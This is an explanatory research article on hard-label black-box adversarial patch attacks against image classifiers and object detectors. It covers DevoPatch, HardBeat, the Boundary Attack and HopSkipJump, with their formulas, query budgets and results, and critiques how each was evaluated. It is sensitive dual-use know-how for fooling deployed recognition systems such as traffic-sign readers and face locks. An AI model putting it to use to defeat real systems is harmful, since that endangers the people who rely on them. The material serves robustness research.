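# Hard-label black-box patch attacks: fooling image models when only the predicted class is visible

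## What is a hard-label patch attack?

A hard-label patch attack is a way to make an image classifier output a wrong class by changing only one small region of a picture. The attacker can see which class the classifier outputs for each picture, but not its confidence values or internal workings. Researchers use these attacks to measure how easily someone without inside knowledge could make a recognition system fail.

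An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. Many experiments in this field use the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The network computes a score for every class, and the class with the highest score is its top-1 label. A "hard label" is the top-1 label without its score. Attacks that use only this label are also called "decision-based".

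A query consists of sending one image to the model and receiving one answer, and the query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows 10,000 queries per image when any wrong class will do and 50,000 when the attacker wants a particular one. The paper gives practical reasons for keeping the number low: queries cost money, and a long run of nearly identical images can alert the system's operator.

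### The patch as a formula

Take a source image $x$ of $H \times W$ pixels, whose true class is $y$. Chen and colleagues write the patched image as

$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot \delta$$

Here $M$ is the mask, a grid of the same height and width as the image, with a 1 at every pixel the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else. The array $\delta$ holds the colours of the patch. It is the same size as the image, but only its entries where $M$ is 1 have any effect. The multiplication is done pixel by pixel in each colour channel, so the result keeps the original pixel where $M$ is 0 and uses the colour from $\delta$ where $M$ is 1.

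So the patch does not tint or blend, and nothing limits how far a colour inside it may move. This separates patches from the older kind of adversarial example, in which the attacker changes every pixel of the image by an amount too small to notice. A patch is usually in plain sight. The attacker economises on area instead:

$$\min_{M,\,\delta}\ \|x - x'\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq y \ \ \text{(untargeted)} \quad \text{or} \quad f(x') = t \ \ \text{(targeted)}$$

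Here $\|\cdot\|_0$ is the number of pixels that differ between the two images, $f$ is the classifier, and $t$ is a class the attacker has chosen. If the picture shows a stop sign, an untargeted attack succeeds if the label is anything except "stop", while a targeted attack might need exactly "speed limit 30". With 1,000 classes, 999 labels satisfy the untargeted condition and only one satisfies the targeted condition, which is the main reason targeted patches are larger.

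A patch attack also requires the ones in $M$ to form a connected region, since scattered single pixels could satisfy the formula alone. Many methods restrict the region further, to a rectangle, but the search space is still enormous. An image of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 635 million upright rectangles, and each pixel inside one can take any of about 16.8 million colours. *GRAPHITE* (Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2020), a paper on attacking traffic-sign recognition with stickers, proves that finding an optimal attack under a limit on mask size is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance in reasonable time. Practical methods therefore look for a small patch rather than the smallest one. A published patch area is an upper bound on the smallest area that works, and a better search might find a smaller patch.

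Vision transformers are networks that cut their input into square tiles, which the literature also calls patches. Some attacks on these networks are called "patch-wise", but they differ from the patch attacks described here. *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2022) presents PAR, which starts with noise over the whole image and removes it tile by tile. *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) presents AdvViT, which spreads low-frequency noise over the tiles.

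### Levels of access

How an attacker searches for a patch depends on what information they can get from the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel to raise the probability of the target class. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) made the original patches this way in *Adversarial Patch*.

In a transfer attack, an attacker without the target model's weights trains or downloads a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes the result also fools the target. This needs no queries to the target, but it does need a suitable substitute and usually data similar to the target's training data. Patches transfer rather poorly. Chen and colleagues made white-box patches on one of three ImageNet models of different design (a convolutional network, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer) and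 tried them on the other two. The patches produced some wrong class in 5.3% to 21.6% of cases, and the chosen class in at most 0.2%. Each patch was made on a single substitute, which makes transfer harder. Brown and colleagues trained one patch on four ImageNet models together and tested it on a fifth, where it worked far better than pasting in a photograph of a real toaster, the chosen class. Their printed patch also had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

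A score-based attack queries the target itself and receives class probabilities or other confidence values. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks on whole images, describe the quantity that such an attack pushes down. In slightly different notation it is the margin

$$\Delta = p_y(x') - \max_{j \neq y}\, p_j(x')$$

or the score of the true class minus the best score among all the others. When the margin reaches zero, the label is on the point of changing. The margin is useful long before that. Suppose a trial patch lowers the score of the true class from 0.90 to 0.80 and raises no other class above 0.10. The label has not changed, yet the attacker knows that the patch is an improvement and can build on it.

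*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes hard-label access as a setting where the attacker can send inputs to the model, for example through an online interface, and see the top-1 label, but has no access to the architecture, parameters, gradients or output probabilities. A trial patch that doesn't change the top-1 label therefore gives the attacker the same answer as no patch at all.

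These levels can't be strictly ranked, because a transfer attacker may know a lot about the training data but never query the target, while a hard-label attacker knows nothing about the data but may query the target thousands of times.

Whether real systems return only a label is less settled than the literature suggests. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, list face identification, autonomous cars and voice assistants as systems where an outsider can observe only the final decision. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) says that cloud vision services and biometric recognisers "often" reveal only the top-1 label. But when Brendel and colleagues attacked two models from Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the web, the service returned a confidence score with each class,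 which their attack did not use. Tao, An and colleagues (2023), in *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack*, trained their own house-number classifiers on Clarifai and Microsoft Azure, then attacked them using only the labels. These experiments show that an attack on a commercial platform can work without scores, but they don't identify a platform that withholds them.

Feng and colleagues have a better argument for the setting. A deployed model must reveal its decision to be useful, even when everything else about it is secret. Anyone standing in front of a face-recognition lock, for example, can see whether it opens. Hard-label access is therefore best understood as the minimum that any user of a system has, though an interface may reveal more.

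### One image or many

An image-specific patch is made for a single picture. The optimisation problem above describes this kind of patch, and Chen and colleagues' DevoPatch produces it. The attacker must know the exact picture in advance and be able to change its pixels, as someone uploading a file can.

A universal patch has to work on pictures the attacker has never seen, like a sticker that fools a camera whatever else is in view. HardBeat, the method of Tao and colleagues, makes these, and its objective turns the earlier problem around:

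$$\max_{M,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}\big[\,f(x') = t\,\big]$$

The expression $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X}$ is an average over a set of images $X$, so the attacker maximises the share of images that the model assigns to class $t$. Tao and colleagues set the size of this universal patch beforehand, at under 5% of the image. With an image-specific patch, the attacker instead looks for the smallest patch that succeeds.

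The two types of patch also differ in how they use queries. An image-specific patch requires a new search for each picture, while a universal patch requires only one search but has to be tested on many pictures to judge each candidate. Tao and colleagues assume that the attacker has 100 images and 50,000 queries, so the attacker can test at most 500 candidates on the full set.

Papers in this area report three measures:

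- **Attack success rate (ASR):** the share of attacked images that end up with a wrong class or, in a targeted attack, with the chosen one.
- **Average patch area (APA):** the mean share of the image that the patch covers, taken over successful attacks only.
- **Average number of queries (ANQ):** the mean number of queries charged to an attack, under a counting rule that differs between methods.

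On a 224 × 224 pixel image, an APA of 10% is equivalent to a square about 71 pixels on a side. For a universal patch, the ASR is the proportion of unseen test images that the model assigns to the target class when that same patch is applied to each.

### A short history

Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch in 2017. They optimised it over random photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work almost anywhere in a scene. In their best-known demonstration, the VGG16 classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch next to the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. According to *PatchCleanser* (2021), a paper on defences, a concurrent attack named LaVAN produced similar localised noise for digital images only, and both attacks needed access to the model's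 internals.

The same year, Brendel and colleagues showed that an attacker can fool complex image models using only their labels, though with noise over the whole image rather than a patch. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a wrong label and gradually moves it towards the original picture in small random steps, keeping a step only if the label is still wrong. The final noise was about as faint as that of white-box attacks, but reaching it took many more queries. On one ImageNet model, the attack needed 1.2 million queries on average to converge, while the white-box method DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes. The noise became hard to see well before convergence. Zhou and colleagues call the Boundary Attack the first hard-label attack. Brendel and colleagues claim only that it is the first effective one for complex models and natural images, and they cite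 older label-only attacks on simpler classifiers.

Black-box patch attacks existed by 2020, but they relied on scores. The earliest in Chen and colleagues' account, the Hastings Patch Attack, places single-colour rectangles by random sampling. PatchAttack searches with a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward. *Back in Black* (2021), a survey of black-box attacks, explains that the agent's reward is based on the logarithm of the class probability, which a hard-label attacker can't see. *Sparse-RS* (2020) replaces the agent with random search. Its universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels made a VGG model predict the attacker's chosen class 70.8% of the time.

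In 2023, several groups combined the two lines of work. Chen and colleagues presented DevoPatch as the first study of patch attacks that use only the label, and Tao and colleagues presented HardBeat as the first universal version. *Efficient Decision-Based Black-Box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition* applied the idea to video.

DevoPatch has a fair claim to be the first hard-label patch attack if a patch has to be one connected region. On a looser definition, GRAPHITE, by Feng and colleagues, came first. It uses hard labels to find small perturbed regions on traffic signs, and its masks can take any shape and may consist of several pieces. The sign model distinguishes 43 classes, which makes 1,806 pairs of a true class and a target class. When Feng and colleagues relaxed the requirement that an attack survive changes of viewpoint and lighting, they found a successful one for 92.2% of those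 pairs, with 566 queries on average and a mask covering 10.5% of the image. Their problem was much smaller than DevoPatch's, with images of 32 × 32 pixels and 43 classes compared with ImageNet's 1,000.

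## How much is lost when the attacker sees no scores?

A classifier's scores shift a little with almost any change to the picture, but its label stays the same until a change crosses a class boundary, where another class's score becomes the highest.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) explains what the scores are good for. An attacker who sees them can rebuild the loss, the number that a white-box attack would minimise, and evaluate it for any picture. Differences can then stand in for gradients. To estimate how the loss $L$ changes in a random direction $u$, the attacker takes a small step of length $h$ and computes

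$$\frac{L(x+hu)-L(x)}{h}$$

Multiplying each such number by its direction and averaging over many directions gives an approximate gradient, a method called zeroth-order optimisation. If $L$ depends only on the label, the two terms in the numerator are equal for nearly every step, so the estimate is zero. In the rare case where a boundary lies between the two points, the fraction is large, and its size depends mostly on $h$. *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper on label-only attacks, calls gradient estimation from top-1 labels very inefficient. Searches that don't estimate gradients have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues point out that the loss changes only when the label does, so a search discards many candidates that could have led to a successful attack.

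### Counting the bits

An attacker who checks only whether the model returned the target class learns at most one bit per query, because the answer is either yes or no. A full label from 1,000 classes carries at most $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, and it reaches that maximum only if every class is equally likely to be returned.

Compare this with what it takes to specify a patch. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers 5% of a 224 × 224 image. It has 2,500 pixels at 24 bits of colour each, or 60,000 bits. The position and size of a rectangle take far less. If two opposite corners must differ in both row and column, the number of choices is

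$$\binom{224}{2}^2 = 24{,}976^2 = 623{,}800{,}576$$

which is about 29 bits. (The total of 635 million also includes rectangles a single pixel wide or high.)

With its random choices fixed, a search that receives $N$ yes-or-no answers can end in at most $2^N$ different patches. So 50,000 yes-or-no queries, the budget that Chen and colleagues allow for a targeted attack, aren't enough to single out an arbitrary 50 × 50 patch. If each query returned the full label instead, the attacker would still need at least 6,000 queries.

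But the attacker can use any patch that works. If one patch in a million worked, blind guessing would find one after about a million tries, and the attacker would need only 20 bits of information instead of the 60,000 needed to specify an arbitrary patch. Nobody knows what share of patches succeed, so although the bound shows that the attacker can't reach every patch within the budget, it doesn't rule out a successful attack.

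Patch-RS, the patch attack in *Sparse-RS*, shows how loose the bound is. It uses scores only to check whether a new trial beats the best so far, so it too gets about one bit from each query. The colours of a 20 × 20 patch take 9,600 bits to specify, yet half of Patch-RS's untargeted attacks on a VGG model with patches of that size succeeded within about 429 queries.

Scores help mainly by letting the attacker check whether a change improved the attack, which happens at many points along the way. With only labels, the attacker can check only whether the label has changed, and it almost never has. If it changes once in 1,000 tries, each query yields 0.011 bits on average, and the attacker needs about 88 queries to learn one bit. For the same reason, 29 queries won't necessarily find a rectangle that takes 29 bits to specify, since the attacker can only ask questions by submitting images.

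### How the score-based attacks search

The oldest of the main methods goes back to *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2016), which proposed a way to sample occlusions, distortions and lighting changes that cause misclassification. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) named the occlusion version the Hastings Patch Attack (HPA) and used it as a baseline. HPA places grey rectangles on the image and moves and resizes them by Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a random walk that accepts each proposed step with a probability based on how the new state compares with the old one. In the *PatchAttack* tests, HPA placed three rectangles, used the whole query budget for sampling and kept the best sample.

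Yang and colleagues replaced the random walk with a reinforcement-learning agent in their Monochrome Patch Attack (MPA). The agent is a small recurrent network that outputs the corners of the rectangles one coordinate at a time, and in one version their colours as well. It then receives a reward,

$$r = \ln p_t - \frac{A}{\sigma^2} \ \ \text{(targeted)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = \ln(1-p_y) - \frac{A}{\sigma^2} \ \ \text{(untargeted)}$$

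where $p_t$ and $p_y$ are the model's probabilities for the target class and the true class, $A$ is the covered area, and $\sigma$ sets how heavily area counts. Training makes placements that earned a high reward more likely in the next round.

A plain rectangle can hide the evidence for one class but adds none for another, so Yang and colleagues also built the Texture-based Patch Attack (TPA). They used a VGG19 network to extract texture statistics from the regions of ImageNet training photographs that mattered for each class, then generated 30 texture images for each of the 1,000 classes. The agent chooses a texture of the target class, a square crop from it and a place to paste the crop. The squares have a fixed size, so this reward has no area term. If one square isn't enough, another agent adds a second, and so on up to a limit. Allowing several separate squares makes the task easier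 than finding a single connected patch.

*Adv-watermark* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2020) takes a fixed logo or piece of text and searches for the horizontal position, vertical position and transparency that minimise the probability of the true class. The search maintains a population of candidates. It improves each one with random jumps followed by local minimisation, mixes the old and improved values, and keeps whichever candidate gives the lower probability. This isn't strictly a patch attack, because the original pixels show through the translucent watermark.

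Patch-RS has the simplest search. It starts with randomly placed squares of extreme colours inside a patch of fixed size. At each step it changes either the patch's location or part of its content, and keeps the change only if the loss falls. The changes shrink as the search goes on. For untargeted attacks the loss is the margin, and for targeted attacks it is the cross-entropy, which falls as the target's probability rises. On the same VGG model, with one 20 × 20 patch and 10,000 queries, Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% of images and TPA on 46.1%. A white-box attack, which has full access to the model, reached 98.3%, so random search with scores came fairly close.

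### What scores allow in newer attacks

Score-based attacks have since moved on to object detectors, systems that draw boxes around objects and give each box a class and a confidence value. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, present PatchBandit, which searches for the location, pixels and size of a patch together. Its reward is the fall in confidence of the class that the detector originally ranked highest. For the location, it keeps a running estimate of which places pay off, draws a random sample from that estimate and tries the place that comes out best. It then tests $M$ random changes $\epsilon_i$ to the patch $\theta$ and updates

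$$\theta \leftarrow \Pi\Big(\theta + \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\tilde r_i\,\epsilon_i\Big)$$

Here $\tilde r_i$ is the reward of trial $i$ minus the average reward over the $M$ trials, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the colours in the valid range. If progress stalls, the attack enlarges the patch.

This update depends on confidence values. If the detector returned only class names, the $M$ rewards would nearly always be equal, so every $\tilde r_i$ would be zero and the patch wouldn't change.

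MohajerAnsari and colleagues count an attack as successful when confidence in the original class falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images for the detector YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for the transformer-based YOLOS. The median patch covered 8.3%, 0.9% and 8.3% of the image, respectively. These rates aren't comparable with success rates on classifiers, since an object can drop below the confidence threshold without the detector labeling it as something else.

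The query figures are less clear. For YOLOv5, the main results table gives a median of 1,079 queries, while another table gives 49 for what appears to be the same configuration. For Faster R-CNN, the two figures are 177 and 8. Only the YOLOS figure, 290, is the same in both tables. The confidence-drop column also lists 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which can't be an average drop if 89.7% of the images lost at least 0.25. Even the higher query counts are modest, though, so the broad conclusion that such attacks need few queries when scores are visible probably still holds.

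It is also unclear how much the choice of location contributes. A variant without the contextual placement did slightly better on YOLOv5, at 78.9%, although the paper's conclusion gives placement a key role. The physical test was small, using a printed patch on bottles and reporting results for four conditions. In two of them YOLOv5 predicted the wrong class, and in the other two it still predicted "bottle" but put the box in the wrong place.

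A paper with "black-box" in its title may describe an attack that needs the model's scores. *BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) trains a patch in what it calls a "true black-box setting", where the adversary has minimal access to the model, but the attack is score-based because it requires class probabilities. Its objective contains the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a class. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the patch, measures the change in the expected cross-entropy and estimates a gradient from it.

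BB-Patch lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.0% to 34.2% for ResNet-50 and from 64.1% to 35.9% for VGG16. Kumar and colleagues do not state the patch size or the number of queries. They compare BB-Patch with the white-box patch of Brown and colleagues but not with a plain patch of the same size, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from covering part of the image. The paper provides weak evidence about black-box attacks in general and no evidence about hard-label attacks.

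### The same attacks with labels only

Chen and colleagues ran the five older attacks on ImageNet models that returned only the top-1 label. Since these attacks expect scores, they turned each label into a set of pseudo-scores by label smoothing, a technique that normally serves to soften the training labels of a classifier. In its usual form, with $K$ classes and a smoothing constant $\varepsilon$, it gives

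$$\tilde p_j = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } j \text{ is the returned label}\\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the returned class gets 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. The attack receives scores in the format it expects, but they contain no more information than the label.

The table compares the attacks' success rates with only labels to their success rates with real scores. Patch areas are in brackets. The label results are for ResNet-152, and the score results are for ResNet-50, or ResNet-101 for Adv-watermark, so small differences mean little. The score results for HPA, MPA and TPA come from Yang and colleagues, and the other score results come from the papers that introduced the attacks.

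| Attack | Untargeted, scores | Untargeted, labels | Targeted, scores | Targeted, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPA | over 99% (18.1%) | 98.8% (28.5%) | 23.2% (71.5%) | 0% |
| MPA, with colour | 100% (5.4%) | 99.5% (14.1%) | 25.9% (18.5%) | 1.8% (35.9%) |
| TPA, squares of 4% with scores | over 99% (5.1%) | 84.8% (10.1%) | 99.7% (10.0%) | 82.0% (24.1%) |
| Adv-watermark, university logos with scores | 66% (6.3%) | 44.7% (10.1%) | not tested | not tested |
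| Patch-RS | 79.5% (0.8%) | 55.4% (10.1%) | 55.6% (3.2%) | 0.1% (24.1%) |

Patch-RS loses the most. Its untargeted success rate fell even though the patch was more than twelve times larger, and in the targeted test it succeeded on only one image out of 1,000 (0.1%). This is because Patch-RS keeps a change only if the loss falls, and with pseudo-scores the loss can't fall until the label changes, when the attack is already over. Until then, it rejects every trial and goes back to its random starting patch. It also tries new locations within a range that shrinks over time, so it uses most of the budget close to where it started.

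HPA and MPA still fool the model almost every time when any wrong class counts as success. Covering enough of an object with a plain rectangle will usually change the label, whether or not anything guides the search. But both attacks need larger patches, and MPA's were about two and a half times as large as with scores. MPA still has some guidance, because the area term in its reward doesn't depend on the model. Once a rectangle changes the label, the agent can still learn that a smaller one gets a higher reward.

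In a targeted attack, the same term probably hurts. Before the first hit, every placement gets the same pseudo-score, so the agent can raise its reward only by shrinking its rectangles. But the missing scores aren't the only reason for MPA's 1.8%. It reached only 25.9% with scores, because a plain rectangle rarely looks like the target class.

TPA is the exception, with 82.0% targeted success from labels alone. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its textures. A crop from the texture of a lionfish already resembles a lionfish to the model, so a fair share of placements made without scores will produce that label. The textures supply information that the attacker would otherwise have to get through queries. The attack still needed an average of 12,614 queries, and a texture dictionary made from the target model's training data, which Chen and colleagues consider unrealistic for an outsider.

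The pattern was the same for the two other models tested, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer. Patch-RS reached 42.1% and 63.5% in untargeted attacks but at most 0.5% in targeted ones, while TPA reached 71.8% and 91.0% in targeted attacks.

### Was it a fair test?

The test is reasonable if the question is whether a published score-based attack still works when the operator hides the scores. Chen and colleagues kept the query budgets the same and gave the attacks all the information in a label. Someone who downloaded Patch-RS and connected it to a label-only service in this way would probably see similar results.

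It is much less convincing as a measure of how much scores help, because nobody who knew that only labels were available would run Patch-RS in this form. For example, accepting changes that leave the loss equal would at least let the patch drift away from its starting point. TPA may have had a similar handicap. Its original version stops training an agent once the reward has barely changed over three rounds. That makes sense with scores, but with pseudo-scores the reward is normally flat. If Chen and colleagues kept this rule, it may have ended some attacks early.

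There was also a better conversion available. Chen and colleagues say that their use of label smoothing was inspired by *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), but that paper gets its substitute score in a different way. It adds random noise to the image many times, queries each noisy copy and averages the results:

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[R(x+\delta)\big]$$

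Here $\delta$ is the noise and $R$ depends on where the target class ranks among the labels that the model returns. With only the top-1 label, $S$ in effect measures the share of noisy copies that the model assigns to the target class. This share can rise from 40% to 60% while the label of the image itself stays the same, so a search can use it to measure progress, which label smoothing does not allow.

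With the averaging done over 50 copies per candidate, 10,000 queries are enough to test only 200 candidates, and 50,000 are enough for 1,000. The averaging also works only near a decision boundary. If the current patch is a jumble of coloured squares and the target is "lionfish", the model will classify all 50 copies as something else, and the substitute score will give no more guidance than the label. I therefore expect this conversion to help untargeted attacks more than targeted ones, though Chen and colleagues didn't try it.

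A bigger problem for the targeted comparison is that the attacks start with different material. Patch-RS starts with random colours and TPA with textures of the target class. DevoPatch, which succeeded on every image, starts with a photograph of the target class. The gap between 0.1% and 100% therefore reflects both a search designed for labels and a better starting point. The ImageNet comparison doesn't include a run in which Patch-RS starts with the same photograph, which would have separated the two effects.

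## Why does the search start from a picture of another class?

To guide a label-only search, attackers usually start with a picture that the model already assigns to the class they want. An attacker who wants the label "lionfish" can take any photograph of a lionfish and confirm its label with one query. The attacker then changes this photograph step by step towards the source image, the picture under attack, and undoes any step that loses the label.

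When the search starts from a picture of another class, the attacker already has the label they want and only has to keep it while making the change smaller. This suits the hard-label setting because the attacker can measure progress, as the distance between two pictures or the area of a patch, without querying the model. The attacker needs a query only to check whether the model still predicts that label.

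### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced this approach for complex image models in their Boundary Attack, and they describe it as inverting the logic of essentially all earlier attacks. They assume the attacker knows at least one change, however large, that produces the wanted label. For a targeted attack, the attacker can start from any picture that the model assigns to the target class. For an untargeted attack, the attacker starts from an image of random colours and redraws it if the model gives it the source image's label.

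In each round, the attack first adds random noise and rescales the picture to keep it at the same distance from the source image. If the label stays the same after this sideways move, the attack takes a small step straight towards the source image and checks the label again. It adjusts the size of the sideways moves so that about half of them keep the label. Over a short enough distance the boundary between classes is nearly flat, so a sideways move has an even chance of landing on either side. If far fewer than half keep the label, the moves are too long. The attack has converged when the steps towards the source image shrink to zero.

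Each query at the decision boundary also gives more information, because a yes-or-no answer provides a full bit when both answers are equally likely.

In one of Brendel and colleagues' examples, the source image shows a tiger cat and the attack starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, a human clearly sees a cat and no trace of the dog, but the model still labels the picture "Dalmatian". The starting point doesn't seem to matter much in the end, at least for untargeted attacks. Ten runs on the same image ended in two different solutions at similar distances from the original.

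### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that loses the label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use those failures as information. (This is a different Chen from the lead author of the DevoPatch paper.)

The attack begins with a binary search. It blends the starting picture with the source image, half and half, and checks the label. If the label stays the same, the next blend contains more of the source image. If it changes, the next blend contains less. Each query halves the remaining interval, so 20 queries locate a point where the label changes, with a precision of about one part in a million.

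At that point $z$, the attack tries $B$ small random steps of length $\delta$ in directions $u_b$ and computes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(z+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the picture still has the wanted label and $-1$ if it doesn't. Directions that keep the label count in favour and directions that lose it count against, so the average points roughly away from the boundary and into the wanted class. This works only close to the boundary. Elsewhere every $\phi$ has the same sign and $\hat g$ is just an average of random directions. The full version also subtracts the mean of $\phi$ from each term, which reduces the noise when the two answers are unevenly split.

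The attack then moves $z$ along $\hat g$, halving the step until $z$ keeps its label, and runs another binary search towards the source image. It repeats this cycle, starting with 100 random directions and using more each time.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright compared both attacks against a ResNet-50 model, using 100 ImageNet pictures. The table gives the median distance from the source image. This distance is the square root of the summed squared colour differences, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1.

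| Attack | Task | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| Boundary Attack | targeted | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| HopSkipJump | targeted | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

The targeted attacks do far worse than the untargeted ones at every budget, partly because the task is stricter. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright also blame the starting image. Their untargeted attacks began with the source image, mixed with just enough random noise to change its label. Their targeted attacks began with an arbitrary photograph of the target class, which they say may trap the search in a bad local minimum, a solution that no small step improves. They left better starting points to future work.

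### From blending to cropping

A patch attacker can't blend two whole pictures. Mixing even 1% of a lionfish into every pixel would count as changing the entire image. DevoPatch, the method of Chen and colleagues, therefore leaves the target image's pixels as they are and reduces how many of them it uses. In the patch formula, the target image $x_t$ takes the place of the free colours $\delta$:

$$x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot x_t$$

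The attacker takes the colours from the photograph without using any queries, so only the mask $M$ is left to search for. DevoPatch restricts the mask to an upright rectangle, which can be described by the row and column of two opposite corners. The attacker therefore has to find only four whole numbers, which amount to 29 bits.

If the rectangle covers the whole picture, the patched image is the target image, which already has the label the attack needs. DevoPatch starts with a smaller rectangle where it can and uses the full picture otherwise. The method therefore guarantees its 100% success rate, and the patch area is the better measure of how well the search worked.

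The formula also keeps each pixel from the target image in its original position, so if the lionfish's head is in the top left corner of its photograph, it can only appear in the top left corner of the source image. The texture attack TPA chooses the crop and the place to paste it separately. DevoPatch could do the same, which would let the attacker put the most recognisable part of the target wherever it works best. Describing a candidate would then take six numbers instead of four, or about 44 bits instead of 29, which is still tiny compared with searching for colours. Chen and colleagues don't report such a version.

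The starting image also matters more in a patch attack than in a whole-image attack. The Dalmatian disappears as the Boundary Attack proceeds, but the patch DevoPatch produces is still an unaltered piece of the target photograph, so the new label may not always be wrong.

### How much does the choice of picture matter?

Chen and colleagues tested this on ResNet-152 in three ways. They first kept the source images fixed and drew the target images at random five times. The mean patch area was 9.86% ± 0.07 for untargeted attacks and 22.77% ± 0.60 for targeted ones. The paper's main results, 10.00% and 23.78%, come from the first draw, which gave the largest patches of the five in both tasks, so they aren't the product of a lucky draw.

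They conclude that the random choice has very little effect. That is true of the average over 1,000 attacks, but it doesn't follow for a single attack, because good and bad pictures cancel out in the average. If the draws are independent, a spread of 0.60 in a mean of 1,000 areas corresponds to a spread of

$$0.60 \times \sqrt{1000} \approx 19$$

percentage points for one source image. Five draws give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the result is compatible with some target pictures being much better than others for a given source image. For untargeted attacks the same calculation gives about 2 points.

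An attacker with one important source image might therefore gain a lot by trying several target pictures. A targeted search reached its smallest patch after about 1,260 queries on average, so the budget of 50,000 was enough to try dozens of pictures. Chen and colleagues nevertheless reject this approach because it multiplies the number of queries.

The second test used 100 pictures from the internet instead of ImageNet's validation set. Every attack succeeded with both kinds, and the mean patch areas were similar:

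| Model | Untargeted, dataset | Untargeted, internet | Targeted, dataset | Targeted, internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.77% | 10.49% | 24.10% | 25.55% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 15.79% | 14.83% | 29.80% | 26.34% |
| Mixer-B (MLP-Mixer) | 15.01% | 15.91% | 25.73% | 25.43% |

The internet pictures gave smaller patches in four of the six comparisons. The attacker therefore doesn't need the model's training data, which TPA needed for its textures. The test is limited, though, because ImageNet's photographs also came from the web. It doesn't show how the attack would do with drawings or pictures from a very different camera.

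In the third test, Chen and colleagues replaced the target image with a single colour. Untargeted attacks still succeeded almost every time, with mean patch areas from 13.5% for yellow to 15.3% for white. Using a photograph instead of a plain colour reduces the area by roughly a quarter to a third.

In targeted attacks the single colours almost always failed, but the exact rate is unclear. The table lists success rates of 0.07 to 0.12 in a column that otherwise contains percentages. A single run on 1,000 images can only give multiples of 0.1%, so most of these values can't be percentages from one run. Taken alone, this suggests they are fractions, meaning 7% to 12%.

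Other evidence suggests the opposite. The attacks used only about 120 queries on average. If 12% of them had succeeded after the usual 1,260 queries, those successes alone would have brought the average to about 150. MPA, which can choose its colours, reached only 1.8% on the same model. A plain white picture has one fixed label, which would match a randomly chosen target class in about 0.1% of attacks. The figures might be percentages averaged over several runs, although the paper doesn't mention any.

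On either reading, the test helps explain why DevoPatch does so much better than Patch-RS in targeted attacks. The same search failed on at least 88% of images when it started from a plain colour instead of a photograph of the target class, so its success also depends on the starting image.

### What the heat maps add

Chen and colleagues explain the targeted results with Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to make a heat map of the image regions that raise a given class's score. For the unmodified source image, the map for the target class doesn't focus on the main object. After the attack, the map for the predicted class is centred on the patch. They conclude that the patch has become the region the model relies on most.

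The heat maps are consistent with this, but they add less than they seem to, because the patch is the only thing that changed and so must be responsible for the new label. A heat map for the target class can't show how much of the effect comes from hiding the original object and how much from showing a piece of the new one. Putting a grey rectangle in exactly the same place would help separate the two. The single-colour test comes closest to that, although the search could choose a different rectangle for each colour.

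Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. They usually come from the last convolutional layer, which in a ResNet-152 divides a 224 × 224 image into 7 × 7 cells, each 32 pixels wide. A square patch covering 10% of the image is about two cells across. The paper shows a few examples and doesn't measure how often the map's hottest region coincides with the patch.

Another of the paper's experiments gives better evidence. Chen and colleagues tested how well white-box patches and DevoPatch's patches transfer between models, using the same masks for both. DevoPatch's patches produced the target class in 10.4% to 20.3% of cases, compared with at most 0.2% for the white-box patches. This suggests that DevoPatch's patches contain features of the target class that several kinds of network recognise, as one would expect from a piece of a real photograph.

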